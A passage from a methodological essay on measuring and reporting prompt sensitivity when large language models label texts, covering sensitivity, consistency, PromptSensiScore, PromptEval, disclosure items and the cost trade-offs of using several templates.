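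A study should run at least one template twice to measure how many labels change by chance. If 4 per cent of labels change between identical runs and 6 per cent change between templates, most of the apparent prompt sensitivity is random variation between runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that one run per condition isn't enough to measure this noise.

A study still needs to test other templates when repeated runs agree closely. In Kishore's simulated example, repeated runs of the same prompt and model had an agreement of 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But stable differences between the texts accounted for only about 74 per cent of the variance that affected how a single set of scores ranked them. Most of the rest came from models and prompts that ranked the texts differently. Because the data are simulated, they show how repeated runs can mislead, but not how large the problem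 is in real models.

### Measures for individual texts

Many of B's labels could still change between templates even though its accuracy is steady. The simplest check is the share of texts that get the same label under every template. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) calls this output consistency and uses it to validate a more complicated measure on 50 open models. Like the range, output consistency depends on the number of templates. If a text gets its usual label with probability 0.9 under each template, independently of the others, it has a 59 per cent chance of keeping that label across five templates but only a 28 per cent chance across twelve.

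Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two measures that avoid this problem. For each text $x$, they average the model's label probabilities over $Q$ rephrasings to get $\bar{p}(y \mid x)$. Sensitivity is the entropy of this average, divided by its maximum for $C$ labels:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{y}\bar{p}(y \mid x)\ln \bar{p}(y \mid x).$$

If a Mill Road post gets "support" under four templates and "neutral" under one, its sensitivity is $0.50/\ln 3$, or 0.46. A post that gets the same label every time scores 0, and one that gets every possible label equally often scores 1. The calculation requires no human labels, so a researcher can run it on any texts.

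Sensitivity does not measure whether the labels are right. Llama 3 70B had an average sensitivity of only 0.043 when it sorted texts from Web of Science, an index of scientific papers, into seven fields. Its F1 score was 0.63, so the labels were stable but often wrong. Longer prompts did not reliably help. On a 14-category task, adding detailed descriptions of the categories raised the same model's sensitivity from 0.018 to 0.058 and lowered its F1 from 0.95 to 0.74.

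The formula can also count random variation in answers as prompt sensitivity. If a model chooses "support" or "oppose" at random under every template, its sensitivity is $\ln 2/\ln 3$, or 0.63, even though the template makes no difference. Errica and colleagues largely avoided this by setting the temperature to zero. At higher temperatures, a researcher can run each template several times, calculate the entropy for each, and subtract the average from the total entropy to leave only the part caused by the templates.

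Their other measure, consistency, compares two texts, $x$ and $x'$, that have the same human label:

$$C(x,x') = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|\bar{p}(y \mid x)-\bar{p}(y \mid x')\right|.$$

Suppose another post that supports the closure gets "support" under two templates and "oppose" under three. Its consistency with the first post is $1-\frac{1}{2}(0.4+0.6+0.2)$, or 0.4. Errica and colleagues average this over all pairs in a class. When sensitivity is high, high consistency suggests that the rephrasings cause similar mistakes throughout the class, which a better prompt might fix. If consistency is low, the classifier itself may be the problem. But a model that labels every supportive post "oppose" has perfect consistency, so a study should report accuracy as well.

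Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, measured changes between right and wrong answers. If a model labels text $i$ correctly under $c_i$ of $T$ templates, the text's score is

$$S_i = \frac{c_i(T-c_i)}{T(T-1)/2},$$

which is the share of template pairs with one right answer and one wrong. The average over all texts is the PromptSensiScore. A post labelled correctly under nine of twelve templates scores 27/66, or 0.41. The measure ignores changes from one wrong label to another.

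Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a model as highly robust if its PromptSensiScore is below 0.1. This threshold is too easy to meet on simple tasks. With twelve templates, the score can't exceed twice the error rate when average accuracy is above 92 per cent. Any model with an average accuracy above 95 per cent therefore passes, even if it gets different items wrong under different templates. The measure and its original twelve templates are still in use, for example in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026).

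None of these measures shows the direction of a change, so a text annotation study should also report the share of each label under every template and repeat its main statistical comparison with each set of labels. If shop owners seem less supportive than other residents under three templates and more supportive under two, that reversal matters more to readers than the average sensitivity.

### Estimating accuracy over a hundred templates

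Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed PromptEval to estimate scores for a large set of templates without running every template on every text. In its simplest version, each template $i$ has a quality $\theta_i$ and each text $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

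The method spreads a limited number of tests evenly over templates and texts, then fits this model to the answers. It estimates a template's accuracy by averaging the observed results with predicted probabilities for the texts the template didn't label. With 100 templates and 500 Mill Road posts, a full test would take 50,000 requests. With 1,000 requests, each template would label ten posts and each post would get labels from two templates. Running just two templates on all 500 posts would take the same number of requests.

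The output is an estimated distribution of accuracy. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th for a user with no experience. In their tests on MMLU, the number of evaluations in two to four single-template runs was enough for accurate estimates over 100 templates. The extremes required more data to estimate than the median.

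PromptEval's formula assumes that a better template raises the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for every text. It can't represent a template that raises accuracy on neutral posts but lowers it on opposing ones. PromptEval is therefore suitable for estimating overall accuracy but not for finding posts with unstable labels.

A study with several tasks should report the spread across prompts for each task, because averaging over tasks can hide prompt sensitivity. In Maia Polo and colleagues' full results for 15 open models, accuracy averaged over MMLU's 57 subjects changed relatively little across 100 templates, but within a single subject the best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points.

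The next table compares the measures for $n$ texts, $T$ templates and $M$ models.

| Measure | Question it answers | Needs correct labels | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range, standard deviation | How much does accuracy depend on the template? | Yes | $nT$ |
| Rank correlation | Do models keep their order? | Yes | $nTM$ |
| Sensitivity | How unstable are the labels? | No | $nT$ |
| Consistency | Do texts in the same class get similar labels? | Yes | $nT$ |
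| PromptSensiScore | How often do right answers become wrong, or the reverse? | Yes | $nT$ |
| PromptEval | How is accuracy distributed over many templates? | Yes | about $2n$ to $4n$ for 100 templates |

All of these measures except PromptEval use the same answers, so once a researcher has run every template on every text, calculating another measure takes almost no extra work.

### What to disclose

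Readers can interpret these figures only if they know what the researcher ran. Here is what a study of the Mill Road posts might disclose.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Templates | All five in full, with line breaks and any system prompt |
| Authors | A researcher wrote the first; a named model version paraphrased it four times, using an instruction printed in the appendix |
| Labelled data used in choosing them | 60 posts, none of them in the final test |
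| Labels | "support", "oppose", "neutral", in that order, with definitions |
| Answer restriction | "Return label only" in the prompt; no constrained decoding |
| Extraction rule | Accept an answer that contains exactly one label as a whole word |
| Invalid answers | Count as wrong |
| Compliance | 96 to 100 per cent, with a figure for each template |
| Model | Exact version, dates of use, temperature, token limit and number of runs |

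A study should report who or what wrote each template, because a model may do better with its own wording. Measuring that effect requires testing each model with each writer's templates. The study should also report how many templates the researchers tried and discarded, because five templates kept from a set of 40 will probably vary less than five first drafts.

A study should report compliance with the answer format in its own column so that readers can tell invalid answers from wrong labels. Publishing the raw outputs lets other researchers apply a different extraction rule and see whether a token limit cut answers off before the label.

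It helps to keep the annotation guidelines separate from the rest of the prompt. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) treats the guidelines, the human labels, the prompt and the model as four sources of error. If a researcher clarifies the definition of "neutral" and rewords the instructions at the same time, nobody can tell which change improved the labels.

### A small test of answer formats

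Comparing five templates that all end with "Return label only" can't show whether that restriction affects the labels, but a small crossed test can. The researcher takes two of the templates and writes two versions of each, one asking for only a label and the other asking the model to describe the author's stance in a sentence or two. Both versions use the same task definition, label list, label definitions and posts, which isolates the effect of restricting the answer.

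With 200 posts, this takes 800 requests. A person or a second model then converts the 400 free answers to labels without seeing the human labels or the original posts. If a model does this, a person should check a random sample of its labels. Using two templates shows whether the effect of the restriction depends on the prompt's wording.

The results for one template might look like this:

| Label-only answer | Free answer: support | Free answer: oppose | Free answer: neutral |
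|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 70 | 0 | 14 |
| Oppose | 1 | 66 | 9 |
| Neutral | 2 | 1 | 37 |

The two formats give the same label to 173 of 200 posts. But when the model answers freely, 23 posts become neutral and only 3 stop being neutral, which raises the neutral share from 20 to 30 per cent. An imbalance this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing the 27 changed posts with the human labels would show which format is more accurate.

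This test is too small to detect slight differences in accuracy. If only one of the two formats is right on 12 per cent of the posts, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A study that finds no significant difference should report that margin instead of concluding that the format has no effect.

### What existing guidance covers

Current guidance covers most of these disclosures, though no single document covers them all.

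| Guidance | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Törnberg | Prompts and all parameters; a stability test with several paraphrases | How many paraphrases; who wrote them |
| *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* | Prompts, settings, model version and logs; separate data for choosing and testing | Variation in scores across prompts; who wrote the drafts |
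| Kishore | All wordings and evidence that they are equivalent; parsing rules; rate of unusable outputs | Who wrote the wordings; labelled data used to choose them |
| *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) | Exact template, decoding settings, item order, number of variants, rule for combining scores | Authors; treatment of invalid answers |

Törnberg advises researchers to report every parameter, including defaults, and to measure agreement between paraphrased prompts with Krippendorff's alpha on a subset of the data. He describes this as a shortcut for checking whether a model can code reliably without running a validation procedure. The check can identify an unreliable model, but it can't establish that a stable model's labels are correct, as Llama 3's results on scientific papers illustrate. Elsewhere in the same guidance, he does require validation with at least 20 to 30 texts per category.

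Both Törnberg and the 2026 guide encourage researchers to use a language model to improve or draft prompts. Neither specifically asks them to disclose which model they used or what they told it. A complete log of the drafting process would include both details, but the guide's sample log starts only when the researcher sends the finished prompt to the annotation model.

The guide's procedure could easily produce a sensitivity estimate. The researcher uses 10 to 20 per cent of the labelled texts to develop prompts, 40 to 60 per cent to choose among a fixed set of candidates, and 20 to 30 per cent to test the chosen prompt. The second stage already produces scores for several prompts on the same texts, so reporting all of them would require no more requests to the model. These scores would probably vary less than those of untested prompts, because the researcher has already removed the obvious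 failures.

Guidance for benchmark evaluations is less directly useful for this kind of study. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results, but its practices are voluntary. The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not cover how to interpret results or how evaluators should build their own tests, so it offers little help to a researcher who has written five templates and has to explain why their scores differ.

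Medicine has a reporting checklist for language model studies, TRIPOD-LLM, but few researchers seem to follow it closely. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to 23 studies and found that prompting details were often missing. None of the eight studies covered in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* printed its prompts in full, three didn't report the prompt design at all, and only one cited TRIPOD-LLM. Journals could probably improve reporting more by requiring authors to submit their prompt templates than by adding items to a checklist.

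### The cost of several templates

The obvious objection is that five templates cost five times as much as one. This is true if a study labels every text with every template, but researchers can spread the same number of requests over several templates. Messing's framework, reduced to the parts relevant here, shows how this affects the uncertainty of average accuracy. With $R$ runs per template and post,

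$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{A}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{post}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}\times\text{post}}}{nT} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nTR}.$$

The first term doesn't contain $n$, so adding posts can't reduce it. Suppose the four variances are 0.0025, 0.12, 0.045 and 0.01, which fits a model like A with a standard deviation of 5 points between templates. Each design in the table uses 1,000 requests.

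| Design | Labelled posts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One template, 200 posts, five runs | 200 | 5.8 |
| One template, 1,000 posts | 1,000 | 5.2 |
| Five templates, same 200 posts | 200 | 3.4 |
| Five templates, 200 different posts each | 1,000 | 2.6 |

With one template and 1,000 posts, the usual formula for a percentage would give a standard error of only 1.3 points, because it ignores the choice of template. The last design has the smallest error because the number of posts in its second and third terms is the full 1,000. But it can't show which posts change labels, because each post gets only one template.

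Adding templates helps much less if a model is insensitive to wording. For model B, whose standard deviation between templates is 0.7 points, moving from the second design to the last lowers the standard error only from 1.5 to 1.4 points.

Some real benchmarks resemble this second case. In Messing's test on MMLU, accuracy varied only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across four prompts, and prompt effects accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance. The best plan was to add questions first, then prompts once the questions ran out. On a safety benchmark where judge models scored the answers, the choice of judge accounted for 44 per cent of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5 per cent. A study that uses a judge to score free-form answers may therefore gain more from adding a second judge than from adding another prompt template.

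Messing recommends running a small crossed pilot to find which source of variation matters most. On the safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the original cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost.

For a small annotation study, a reasonable minimum would be five templates and 100 labelled posts, with at least 20 posts per label. At least two people or models should write the templates from the same codebook. The researcher runs all five templates on the 100 posts, then runs one of them a second time and runs a free-answer version of one. That takes 700 requests, or 1.4 per cent of the number needed to label 50,000 posts once. For a collection of only 500 posts, these runs more than double the number of requests, but labelling the 100 posts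 by hand would probably still take more effort than running the templates.

Five templates are enough to find serious instability, but too few to distinguish models that are a few points apart. Kishore recommends six to ten paraphrases for a more stable estimate of how prompts differ, which is sensible when the main purpose is to compare models. If the label shares differ noticeably in the small test, the researcher should label the full collection with at least two contrasting templates and check whether the main finding holds under both.

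Some studies can test only one template, for instance because each answer requires a long reasoning process that uses a lot of compute. They can still publish the template and the compliance rate, and limit their claims to that template.
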